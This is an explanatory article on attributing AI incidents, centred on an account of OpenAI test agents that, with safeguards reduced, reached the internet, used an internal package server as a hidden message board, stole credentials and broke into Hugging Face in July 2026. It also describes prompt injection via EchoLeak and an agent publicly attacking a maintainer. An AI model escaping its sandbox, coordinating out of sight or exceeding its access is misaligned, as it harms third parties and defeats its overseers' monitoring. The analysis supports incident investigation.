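# Determining the cause and culprit of an AI incident

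## What must be established to say who or what caused an AI incident?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use causes harm or a serious breach. Attribution is a reasoned judgement, with a stated level of confidence, about what caused the incident and who is answerable for it. The term comes from cybersecurity, where it usually means working out which person, group or government was responsible for an intrusion. In an AI incident, another possible cause is that the system itself did something nobody asked for.

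The definition leaves the cause open, as does the one *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adopts from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The OECD's definition covers the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system where this leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights or damage to property. An event therefore counts as an incident before anyone knows whether a criminal or a bug caused it.

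Most of the hard cases involve AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, that can take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) describes a cycle in which the agent takes in information, chooses a step, carries it out through a tool, reads the result and starts again. The developer is the organisation that trained the model. The operator is the person or organisation running the model at the time of the incident, such as a bank using an assistant it bought. A developer testing its own model is also the operator.

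The right response to an AI incident can depend on who or what caused it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises at RAND, an American research organisation, in which current and former officials and policy analysts played the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. The players said that an attack by China would be an act of war and would call for a show of strength around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China if possible. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted Beijing's immediate help in locking down networks. Mobilising against China rules out the other two responses. What people say in an invented crisis is weak evidence of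 what they would do in a real one, but the conflict between these responses doesn't depend on who is playing.

### Four explanations for one event

Suppose a hospital finds one morning that its appointment records are gone. (The hospital and everything that happens to it below are invented.) Four kinds of events could explain the empty database.

An AI incident may be an ordinary fault, in which a bug, a misconfiguration or a wrong output causes harm without any hostile person or harmful plan by the system. For example, a hospital's AI scheduling software might misread a date format after an update and delete every booking it classifies as past.

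An AI incident may be deliberate misuse, in which a person or non-state group uses an AI system to cause harm on purpose. For example, an extortionist might tell an agent to break in, wipe the records and leave a ransom note.

The incident may be a state operation, in which a government carries out the act or instructs, directs or controls those who do. For example, a military intelligence unit might run much the same agent during a border dispute, with the ransom note as a pretense.

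The cause may also be autonomous action, meaning harmful conduct that an AI system chose and that no person asked for. For example, a developer asks an agent to collect medical statistics as a test. The agent finds a hospital's data behind a login, breaks in, and deletes the records to hide its traces. "Chose" is shorthand here and doesn't imply that the system has an inner life.

A real incident may fit more than one of these categories. The extortionist may have told his agent to copy files from a single hospital, and the agent may then have wiped the records of three others. That would be misuse at the first hospital and something closer to autonomous action at the rest. A government may discover the date bug and feed the software bookings that trigger it, leaving logs that look like a fault. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025)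 warns of a similar mixture on a larger scale, in which states lose control of agents they built to plan and execute cyber operations autonomously.

An attacker can also complicate the search for a cause by making an attack look like an accident. *Towards AI Forensics* (Schneider and Breitinger, 2020) describes a hypothetical attacker who retrains a delivery drone so that its vision system mistakes the intended victim for a landing zone. The drone drops its parcel on the victim, and the attacker restores the original software before anyone seizes the machine. The incident looks like a recognition error, even though every component worked as the attacker had trained it to.

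It is therefore better to explain each act separately than to give one explanation for the whole incident. In their study of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, Gruber and Hilgert propose that investigators classify each of an agent's actions as directly instructed by the user, derived from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent, or indeterminate. The last category matters as much as the others, because without it investigators would have to assign every unclear action to one of the other three.

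### Cause, culprit and responsibility

Suppose the investigators have concluded that the extortionist is the culprit, but they don't yet know how he got in and haven't decided whether anyone else is also responsible. Each of these three findings rests on different evidence.

An AI incident normally has a chain of technical causes. Ezell and colleagues sort these into system factors (how the developer trained the model and built the software around it), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the material the agent reads) and cognitive errors (visible failures to observe, understand, decide or act, with no assumption of a human-like mind). Their example is EchoLeak, a weakness in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions hidden in material it reads. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made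 the assistant give away confidential data. Researchers reported the weakness and Microsoft fixed it. If a thief had used it first, the software's failure to filter its input and the thief's email would both have been causes, and establishing one would not have ruled out the other.

Herbert Lin's essay for the Hoover Institution, *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, separates three things people mean when they ask who did it: the machine, the person at the keyboard, and the party ultimately responsible. In his invented example, George, working from a keyboard in Greece, takes over a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84, and uses it to attack a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. George is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group. The head of that group recently had dinner with Ivan, a senior officer of Russia's security service, who complained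 about activity at the facility George attacked. The machine is Karen's and the person at the keyboard is George, but forensic work on the computers cannot settle whether Russia is responsible, partly because facts are missing and partly because states have not agreed how much involvement makes a government responsible.

Responsibility, the last of the findings, is a judgement under legal or moral rules, and those rules can assign it before the facts are established. Lin gives the example of a missile from a country's navy hitting an American vessel. The United States holds that country responsible, and the country has to show that the captain acted on his own. No settled convention of this kind exists for cyber incidents. An AI agent that exceeds its orders raises the same problem as the captain, except that it cannot be court-martialled. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) also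 distinguishes blame or legal liability for an incident from the duty to prevent another one. It divides that duty among developers, operators, testing partners and the platforms that agents pass through, so a platform may have a duty to improve its safeguards even if it is not to blame for the incident.

In the same study, Lemieux and Abouzeid were more often confident about who had acted in an AI incident than about why. They rated each of the sixteen entries in their record twice, once for confidence that an autonomous agent had performed the acts and once for confidence in the stated reason. Thirteen entries got a clear "high" on the first scale, but only one, a set of academic pricing experiments, did on the second. In a typical entry, on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, confidence is high that OpenAI's agents were the actors but medium and contested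 about why they did it. Some of the gap comes from how Lemieux and Abouzeid chose their cases. They left out human-directed misuse and drew heavily on developers' own disclosures, and a developer that discloses an incident generally knows that the agent was its own. Confidence about the actor is likely to be lower when investigators learn of an incident from the victim's side.

The explanation for an incident can also change while the actor stays the same. In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that Claude had reached real organisations' systems during security exercises. It called this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, partly because the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that by September Anthropic had concluded that this reasoning was biased towards finding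 that they were in a simulation. In the terms used here, the incidents had moved some way from ordinary fault towards autonomous action, though nobody had doubted which models were involved.

### The order of the questions

An investigator has four questions to get through. Was it an attack? Which system acted? Did anyone direct it? On whose behalf?

Lin observes that in cybersecurity, attribution usually becomes a concern only after investigators have settled the first of these by finding foul play, which he equates with intentional harm. Until then, they know only that a computer is misbehaving, possibly because of a bad input or an accidental flaw. In one of his examples, network records indicate that a supervisor's computer deleted a spreadsheet, but she denies deleting it. She may have forgotten, she may be lying, someone may have tricked her, or someone may have used her account. There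 is an intruder to look for in only some of these cases. Lin adds that some behaviour is so likely to come from a deliberate bad act that investigators presume malice.

With AI agents, foul play in Lin's sense is the wrong thing to ask about first, because it depends on intent. An agent may steal a password and break into a database, just as a human intruder would, without any person having intended it. The investigator must then either close the file, since no one meant harm, or presume malice and look for an enemy who doesn't exist. It seems better to ask first whether someone or something got past a barrier without permission, and to leave intention until the third question. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) starts from a similarly open position. In its invented case, an AI assistant at a financial firm begins to steer clients towards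 a fraudulent product, and the plausible causes it lists include both hostile ones, such as poisoned training data, and an ordinary model update.

The question of which system acted corresponds to Lin's attribution to a machine, but it has more layers: the computer that sent the commands, the model that produced them, and the operator's account. A criminal can run a well-known developer's model on a rented server, so identifying the model, even confidently, does not identify the operator.

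The third question has no counterpart in Lin's scheme, which assumes a person at the keyboard. He briefly mentions that the perpetrator might be a program someone has set to run by itself, and that subordinates may go further than their leader intended, which makes responsibility diffuse. With agents, these cases become the main difficulty. In one case that Lemieux and Abouzeid include, an agent running on OpenClaw published a blog post attacking a volunteer software maintainer who had turned down its contribution. The post was public, but the agent had an anonymous operator, who later came forward, and Lemieux and Abouzeid rate their confidence that the agent acted on its own as low.

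If there was a director, the next question is on whose behalf they acted. George, for example, may work for himself, for his gang or for a government. The question still matters if there was no director, because an operator was running the agent for some purpose, and that purpose bears on responsibility even where it doesn't help explain the harm.

Investigators need not answer these questions in order. A spy's report that a leader ordered the operation would answer the last question first, and the others with it. Investigators also differ in what evidence they can access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe three possible investigators in their example of a financial firm. The firm, as operator, has the logs and prompts but can't look inside the model. The developer can check whether the model's training data was poisoned. An outside regulator sees only the assistant's outputs and can draw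 conclusions from them with much less confidence. An investigator's stated confidence therefore means little without a statement of what they had access to.

### Weighing the evidence

Schneider and Breitinger put the central question about a suspect system in comparative form: how likely is it to have made these decisions, compared with other models? The same form serves for the four explanations. A piece of evidence has a likelihood under each of them, which is the probability of finding that evidence if the explanation is true. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. Bayes' rule then gives the arithmetic. Multiply each explanation's prior probability by its likelihood, add up the products, and divide each product by the sum:

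P(explanation | evidence) = P(explanation) × P(evidence | explanation) ÷ sum of these products over all explanations

In the hospital example, before opening the logs, an investigator assigns probabilities of 0.40 each to ordinary fault and deliberate misuse, and 0.10 each to a state operation and autonomous action. All numbers here are invented. The logs show thousands of actions at machine speed. A runaway script could produce that, but most faults don't, so the likelihood under ordinary fault is 0.05. It is 0.5 under misuse and under a state operation, because criminals and spies may use agents or work by hand, and 0.8 under autonomous action. Multiplying each initial probability by its likelihood gives 0.02, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.08. Dividing these by their sum, 0.35, gives about 6% for ordinary fault, 57% for misuse, 14% for a state operation and 23% for autonomous action.

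Then someone finds an AI developer's internal server name in the hospital's logs. A fault in the hospital's own software would almost never put it there (probability 0.001), and outside criminals (0.01) or a foreign intelligence service (0.02) would rarely have reason to. An agent that had got out of the developer's test network might well leave it behind (0.5).

| Explanation | Prior | After machine-speed actions | After server name | After server name, if a state could have planted it |
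|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fault | 40% | 6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Deliberate misuse | 40% | 57% | 5% | 4% |
| State operation | 10% | 14% | 2% | 19% |
| Autonomous action | 10% | 23% | 93% | 77% |

Thousands of actions at inhuman speed are weak evidence that an AI acted autonomously. The probability of seeing such speed is 0.8 under autonomous action and 0.5 under misuse, a likelihood ratio of only 1.6, and misuse remains much more probable after taking it into account. The speed is stronger evidence against an ordinary fault, favouring misuse over a fault by 10 to 1. The server name is less striking than the speed, but it favours autonomous action over misuse by 50 to 1.

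The last column changes one number. It assumes that a state could plausibly have learned the name and planted it as a false flag, which is evidence left so that investigators blame someone else. This raises the likelihood under a state operation from 0.02 to 0.2. The ratio between autonomous action and a state operation drops from 25 to 2.5, and the probability of autonomous action falls from 93% to 77%. The probability falls even if nobody forged anything, because a forgery would have been feasible and useful. The better the forgers are known to be, the weaker a genuine trace is as evidence.

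The priors affect the result more than they seem to. If autonomous action has a prior of 0.01 instead of 0.10, with the rest divided in the same proportions as before, the same two pieces of evidence raise it to about 55%. After allowing for the planted name, it gets only 23%, and the state operation leads with 64%. Two investigators with the same logs can therefore name different culprits without either making an arithmetic mistake. There is also no good statistic for choosing between their priors. Lemieux and Abouzeid say their own collection cannot show how common autonomous misconduct is, because it contains only departures that somebody noticed and disclosed.

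Two assumptions in the example are questionable. The first is that the misuser is an outsider. If an employee of the developer had turned the agent on the hospital, the server name would be just as likely to appear as if the agent had acted autonomously, so it could not distinguish the two cases. The server name is good evidence of which system acted, but it is evidence of whether anyone directed that system only if insider misuse is improbable. The second assumption is that the clues are independent given an explanation, which is what permits multiplying them together. Lin illustrates this with radars, where several weak sightings of the same target add up to a strong one if the radars work independently. But a forger who plants a server name can also plant matching timestamps and a familiar style of code, and an investigator who multiplies in all three has counted one forgery three times.

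## How was the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face traced to OpenAI's agents?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the production systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the agents at the time, so it was both their developer and their operator. Hugging Face spent the following week investigating an unknown intruder. On 19 July, OpenAI began investigating what looked like a separate problem on its own servers. The next day, OpenAI called Hugging Face about some stolen credentials (passwords and digital keys that give access to a service), and the two companies discovered that they were investigating the same incident.

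### What Hugging Face knew on 16 July

Hugging Face published the first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended. The company reported that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the entire attack and had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. It said it had found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and that it had brought in outside forensic specialists and notified law enforcement.

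Hugging Face could therefore say that something had got past its barriers without permission, and roughly what kind of system had done it. The software around the model appeared to be a framework for security research, but Hugging Face didn't know which model was inside. It considered a jailbroken hosted model, which runs on its developer's servers and has been manipulated into ignoring its safeguards. It also considered an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer seeing what they do with it.

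Hugging Face had a log of the attacker's actions, and it explained the log's origin more fully in a longer timeline published on 27 July, which the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The agents had used an outside machine as a base, and Hugging Face had recovered some of their logs from it while fighting off the intrusion. From these it reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and checked them against its own server records. The agents had encrypted many of their commands, and Hugging Face deciphered most of them. The resulting record showed in detail what the intruder did, but it came from a machine the intruder had only used as a base, and it didn't establish who had sent the intruder there.

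Hugging Face also used AI for the analysis. It first submitted the attack commands to leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and did in hours what it said would usually have taken days. It ran the model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company.

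### What OpenAI had seen

Most of what is publicly known about OpenAI's side comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software weaknesses into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were not supposed to have open access to the internet, and they installed software through Artifactory, a package storage program running on OpenAI's own servers. In May, agents in earlier training runs had started using Artifactory to leave notes for each other.

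OpenAI staff noticed parts of this well before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet where they weren't allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. The responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

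Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory, and it went down. The next day, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July OpenAI reported the weakness to JFrog, which makes Artifactory, and on 7 July OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet.

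It is hard to say what OpenAI as a whole knew at this point, because different teams knew different things. According to the report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the message board existed or understand what the agents' messages to one another meant. But the responders of 27 June had identified the message board a week before the outage, and another team had seen it a month earlier. Someone who had put the three observations together would have known that agents with hacking ability had repeatedly reached the internet. The attack on Hugging Face hadn't happened yet, but that person would have had a reason to suspect OpenAI's own agents when news of it came. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, OpenAI says that it is still reviewing how its practices shaped the response.

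Nobody seems to have made this connection when the news came. On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.) The inquiry is fairly good evidence that the people who made it did not suspect OpenAI's own agents. They could have suspected the agents and wanted to learn what Hugging Face had found, but nothing in the published accounts suggests this.

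An alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July eventually led to the answer. OpenAI's monitoring tool had flagged unusual use of accounts connected with Artifactory. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. They did not yet have any indication of a link to Hugging Face. They had caught agents breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, and OpenAI says this activity contributed nothing to the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were therefore detected through separate activity, six days after the intrusion had ended. If they had stopped on 13 July, it is unclear what would have prompted OpenAI to investigate.

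Press accounts date the discovery slightly differently. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* cites two people who told Reuters that OpenAI realised its agent was the source only after Hugging Face's post of 16 July. Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, also citing Reuters, reports that staff found evidence in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. These accounts are consistent with OpenAI's if staff saw over the weekend that agents had escaped and learned on Monday 20 July where they had gone. In all of the accounts, OpenAI identified its agents as the culprits only after Hugging Face went public.

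### The match on 20 July

OpenAI's investigators found that an earlier ExploitGym run had involved a file on a public storage service, which the technical report calls Organization 1. The file led them to a single account that the agents had been using to store data and tools. The account belonged to a customer who had nothing to do with the tests and whose password had leaked online. OpenAI preserved the account's files before removing the public copies, and found credentials for Hugging Face in the preserved files.

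It contacted Hugging Face so that the company could replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them, because it had detected that its intruder had taken them. It also reported that its own investigation had found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account.

The matching credentials were the first and weakest evidence linking the break-in to OpenAI's agents. According to OpenAI's report, the overlap made it "possible" that the two companies were investigating the same incident. That caution was justified, because different attackers can obtain the same credentials. The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, where anyone else could have found them too, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the two that matched were among them.

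The storage account narrowed the range of possible culprits considerably. With so many accounts on such services, two unrelated intruders were unlikely to choose the same stranger's account in the same week. This connected the two investigations but didn't identify anyone, because the account's password was available to anyone who came across it.

Only the server name pointed to a particular company, and someone could have planted it, as with the server name in the invented hospital case. The other two links make that less likely. To frame OpenAI, a forger would have needed to know the name of an internal server, leave it where Hugging Face would find it, and put Hugging Face's credentials in an account that OpenAI's agents were already using. This isn't impossible, because the account was open to anyone with the leaked password, but the forger would have had to know what the agents were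 doing before OpenAI did.

The match showed that OpenAI's systems were involved but gave little evidence of whether anyone had directed them. An intruder in OpenAI's network, or an employee who had told the agents to attack, would have left much the same traces. According to the technical report, OpenAI judged on 20 July only that the activity was "likely related" to the compromise. A day later, OpenAI (2026) said publicly that it now knew its models were responsible, and named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

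The move from "likely" to "know" presumably rested on OpenAI's records of the test runs, though the company hasn't set out what it checked that day. Its later chronology contains much stronger evidence than the match. It records, for instance, that agents posted working Hugging Face credentials to their message board at 05:04 UTC on 11 July, less than half an hour after their first successful access to data from one of Hugging Face's servers. A forger outside OpenAI could not easily have produced that entry. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, later reviewed the agents' transcripts for OpenAI. (A transcript is the stored record of what an agent read, did and wrote.)

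### Why it took both companies

Without OpenAI, Hugging Face could trace the break-in only to bystanders. The agents' outside base was a machine that a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company, was using to run a test application. The storage account belonged to the Organization 1 customer with the leaked password. Both customers were in the position of Karen in Lin's example, whose computer an attacker used. A victim in a hurry to name a culprit could have blamed either of them.

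Hugging Face had the server name, but neither company has said when Hugging Face noticed it or whether it recognised the name as OpenAI's. If it did, it could have suspected OpenAI, but it could hardly have confirmed the suspicion, because it had no access to the test runs and couldn't distinguish OpenAI's agents from an intruder using OpenAI's server. Hugging Face said it learned only that week that OpenAI was responsible, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*.

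Unlike Hugging Face, OpenAI had transcripts that recorded the attack as it happened. But it had a huge number of them (its later review covered millions of training and test runs), and nobody had a reason to search them for an attack on Hugging Face. Even on 20 July, when it had Hugging Face's credentials, OpenAI couldn't tell whether this was the intrusion in the news or a second, unnoticed one. Hugging Face's list of stolen credentials settled the question in one exchange. Hugging Face probably would not have found the answer alone, but it seems likely that OpenAI would have if it had kept reading the transcripts, perhaps weeks later.

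### How good is OpenAI's report as evidence?

OpenAI wrote the technical report about its own role in the incident. This makes the report more believable about whose agents were responsible, since a company has little to gain by admitting to a break-in it didn't commit. Some sceptics suspected OpenAI of using the incident to make its models sound frighteningly capable. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, counted 81 uses of the word "marketing" in one online discussion of it. He replied that Hugging Face would have had to be part of the trick. That seems right, especially because Hugging Face described the intrusion five days before OpenAI admitted anything.

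Later agreement between the companies is weaker evidence, because OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline of 27 July, so that timeline and OpenAI's August report are not independent sources. The match of 20 July is better evidence in this respect, because each company had collected its clues before hearing about the other's.

OpenAI's report deserves more suspicion where it covers the company's own conduct, because OpenAI benefits from a favourable account there. The claim that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board is convenient for OpenAI, and no outsider has publicly confirmed it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the report leaves out the prompt OpenAI gave the agents and contains no code, unlike Hugging Face's account. She also reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood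 to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excludes the alert of 27 June, the outage and the match. OpenAI says that CrowdStrike, a security company, validated its key findings, but CrowdStrike was working with OpenAI's outside lawyers.

The authorities may still provide an independent check. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that in late August Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, and that other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve its documents. Until then, the public had depended on what the two companies chose to release. Fortune (2026) noted that, as of 24 July, neither had given even the exact date of the attack. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, OpenAI's first statement also left out what data the agents had reached and how long they had been inside.

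### What outsiders inferred before OpenAI spoke

For five days, people writing about the case had only Hugging Face's first disclosure to go on. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, from 20 July, correctly reported that the company had not attributed the attack or identified the kind of model. It then related the attack to a future in which state hackers and cybercriminals build their own AI attack tools. Paganini (2026), in *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*, published the same day, concluded that attackers can use autonomous agents without restrictions while defenders struggle to get tools. A reader commenting under Hugging Face's post wondered how "they" were doing this with open weights. Greyling, in *Hugging Face & OpenAI Security Incident*, recalls asking himself whether the agents ran on open models or whether someone had hacked a commercial provider and used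 its models for the attack. He wrote this after the answer was known, so it is weaker evidence of what people thought at the time.

Much of this turned out to be correct. The agents had carried out the intrusion themselves, as Hugging Face said. The model did run without its normal restrictions, because OpenAI had reduced them for the test. The framework was a tool for security research, as it had appeared to be. To their credit, nobody in these articles blamed a particular country or gang, though it would have been easy to do so.

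Hugging Face considered two hypotheses, that the attacker had jailbroken a hosted model or that he had downloaded an open-weight one. In both, it mistakenly assumed that a person wanted to break into Hugging Face and had obtained an AI model to do it. In fact, a developer's test had escaped, and the agents were after material connected with their exam. Leaving this explanation out had the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise under Bayes' rule. Someone who had given an escaped test even a few per cent might have raised that estimate because of the research framework. Developers run such frameworks across thousands of temporary machines when they test models, though a capable criminal could copy the arrangement.

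A wrong guess about the model could also have affected policy. Axios mentioned on 20 July that the Trump administration was weighing a ban on open-source models. If the model had remained unidentified for months, supporters of a ban could have cited Hugging Face's hypothesis that it was open-weight as their leading example, even though only a few people inside OpenAI could use the model that did most of the damage.

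### If OpenAI had stayed silent, kept no logs or been foreign

If OpenAI had found the Hugging Face credentials on 20 July, shut down the tests and told no one, Hugging Face would still have had the server name and the storage account. It had already gone to law enforcement (the FBI, according to Reuters' sources). Investigators could have demanded records from the storage service or a cloud company, and these might have led them to OpenAI's network. Questioned as a suspect, OpenAI could have replied that an unknown intruder had used its servers, and only the transcripts, which OpenAI held, could have disproved that.

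A developer in this position has some reason to keep quiet. Schneier asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and compares the case to the Morris worm, another experiment that got out of control. The next company to find a victim's passwords in its own files may consider whether it could be charged before it calls the victim. A large developer would probably fail to keep such a secret for long, though a small one might succeed. OpenAI says its response involved the whole company, and people with knowledge of it were talking to Reuters before the end of July.

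Missing records would have done more damage than silence, and the records could easily have been lost. OpenAI found the credentials because it preserved the files in the storage account before removing them. Deleting them immediately would have been understandable, since they held stolen passwords on a public site, but OpenAI would then have had no reason to call Hugging Face. Hugging Face got its best evidence, the agents' logs, from a machine that belonged to neither company, while it was trying to remove the intruder. Without those logs, it would have had only its own servers' records. If OpenAI had also kept no transcripts, the two companies could have established that OpenAI's server was involved, but they might still be arguing about who had used it.

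Schneier also asks readers to imagine the same attack by a Chinese company's model, and says it would have been an international crisis. Hugging Face would have had the same kind of evidence: thousands of actions by an unknown agent, a borrowed storage account and the name of a Chinese company's server. But an American subpoena has little force in China, and the company might have needed its government's permission to answer a victim's questions. Even a quick confession would have been weaker evidence of an accident, because a government that had ordered the attack would want the company to claim that a test had escaped. The claim would be nearly as probable under a state operation as under an accident, so its likelihood ratio would be close to 1. The company could have offered its transcripts, but American officials would have had to decide whether to believe them. In the actual case, four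 days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and the match, which would be a long time in a crisis like the one in RAND's exercises.

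## How can a software fault be told from an attack?

Hugging Face knew that something had broken in before it knew what. Often the victim can't be sure there was a break-in, and knows only that a system has stopped working or done something it shouldn't have. The invented hospital is in this position when its bookings disappear, because a misread date format would explain an empty database about as well as an extortionist would. Lin first asks whether the system misbehaved at all. If a clerk typed in the wrong cut-off date and the software deleted everything before it, the program worked correctly even though the hospital lost its records.

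### Working back from the damage

The hospital's investigators should begin by preserving the system. Staff will want to restart the server and restore a backup, but both destroy evidence. The server's working memory may hold the only trace of an intruder's program or of the faulty calculation, and its contents are lost when the power goes off. With patients waiting, the hospital may have to restore the service, but it can copy the memory and disks first. It also needs to keep the exact software version, settings and inputs.

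The investigators then reconstruct the sequence of events by aligning the timestamps in the database, network and scheduling software records. If an update arrived at 02:00 and the deletions began at 02:05, the update may have caused them. If someone also logged in from an unfamiliar address at 01:50, an attack is another possible cause.

Next they try to reproduce the failure on an isolated copy with the same software and bookings. If the bookings vanish again, they can remove suspected causes one at a time. They restore the old version and change nothing else, then reinstall the update and change only the date format. If the deletions stop when the format changes, the date bug is enough to explain the loss.

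An attacker could still have found the bug and set it off, so the investigators also have to look for access or changes that the fault can't explain. For example, a date bug that deletes bookings wouldn't create an administrator account or install a program.

### Sabotage that looked like bad parts

Stuxnet, a malicious program aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, defeated most of this method for a long time. It is widely attributed to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially acknowledged it. The program took over the Siemens controllers that set the speed of the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that separate uranium isotopes. According to an analysis published by the security company Symantec in 2010 and 2011, it ran the motors well above their normal speed for about 15 minutes, left them alone for about four weeks, and then slowed them almost to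 a standstill for 50 minutes.

Iran's centrifuges often broke without sabotage, so a broken rotor was weak evidence of an attack. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, argued in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that the attackers behind Stuxnet could have wrecked many machines at once. He thought they chose slow damage so that Iran's engineers would blame their parts, their design or themselves.

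The program also corrupted the evidence. While it changed the centrifuges' speeds, it sent the operators' screens readings it had recorded during normal running. When an engineer used an infected computer to read the controller's code, the program displayed the original code. A careful investigator at Natanz could therefore have preserved the logs, rebuilt the sequence of events and compared the software with its approved version, and found nothing wrong. Testing a suspect centrifuge on a bench with a clean controller would have misled the investigator further, because the centrifuge would have run normally and the investigator would have blamed the parts that had already broken.

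Investigators need at least one measurement that doesn't pass through the system they suspect. At Natanz, a frequency meter clipped to a motor cable would have shown the false speeds, as would reading the controller from a clean computer. Instead, VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian antivirus company, found the program in June 2010 while investigating why an Iranian customer's computers kept restarting. That autumn, outside analysts worked out what it did to the motors, roughly a year after Iran had begun removing about a thousand centrifuges.

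### Two outages that looked like attacks

On 19 July 2024, Windows computers at airlines, hospitals and banks around the world crashed within a few hours. Microsoft estimated the number at about 8.5 million. An attack was a reasonable first guess because all of these machines ran CrowdStrike security software, which operates deep inside Windows and accepts updates from the company. An intruder who took control of that update channel could have done the same damage.

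CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), published 18 days later, traces the crash to a type of detection rule that the company had added in February 2024. The definition of the rule type listed 21 input fields, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm for five months because every such rule accepted any value in the last field, so the program never checked it. The update of 19 July contained a rule that required a specific value in that field. The program tried to read a 21st value, read past the end of its list, and crashed Windows.

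A crash dump and a comparison of updates both support this account. A crash dump is a copy of part of the memory that Windows saves when it fails. The one CrowdStrike published identifies the company's own driver as the faulty module and shows it trying to read an invalid address. Earlier updates of the same type had worked, the new one differed in its use of the 21st field, and the machines that received it were the ones at risk. CrowdStrike had in effect removed the suspected cause before it started investigating. On 19 July itself, it wrote a patch to check the number of fields, so it seems to have understood the mismatch within a day.

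The miscount explains the crash without an attacker, but an employee who knew about it could still have written the fatal rule on purpose. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) reports that a third-party review confirmed that an attacker could not exploit the bug, and CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) defends this against public claims that one could. But that finding is about whether an outsider could use the flaw to take over a machine, not why someone sent out the rule. The better argument against sabotage is that it would have been a strange use of such access. The company withdrew the file in under an hour and a half and deleting it repaired the machines, whereas a saboteur in that position could have done lasting damage.

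The Iberian blackout took far longer to explain. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Spain had lost about 15 gigawatts of generation, some 60% of what the country was using, in five seconds. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had already ruled out a cyberattack when a judge at Spain's High Court, the Audiencia Nacional, opened an inquiry on 29 April (Spain in English, *Spain’s high court to open investigation as to possible cyberattack*, 2025). The judge wrote in his order that the cause was unknown and that cyberterrorism was one possibility (Audiencia Nacional, 2025).

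The Spanish government set up a committee with one group for the electrical side and another for digital systems, so that neither had to wait for the other. The committee's *Informe no confidencial Comité de análisis 28A*, adopted on 16 June, describes the digital group's search. Six teams examined records from the grid operator and power companies' control centres, prioritising the 15 minutes before the grid collapsed, then the rest of that day, then the preceding week. They looked for unauthorised logins, malicious code, intruders moving from office networks into industrial ones, and unexplained commands. They also studied earlier attacks on other countries' grids to learn what traces to expect. After 49 days, the committee reported no sign of a cyberattack in the organisations it had examined.

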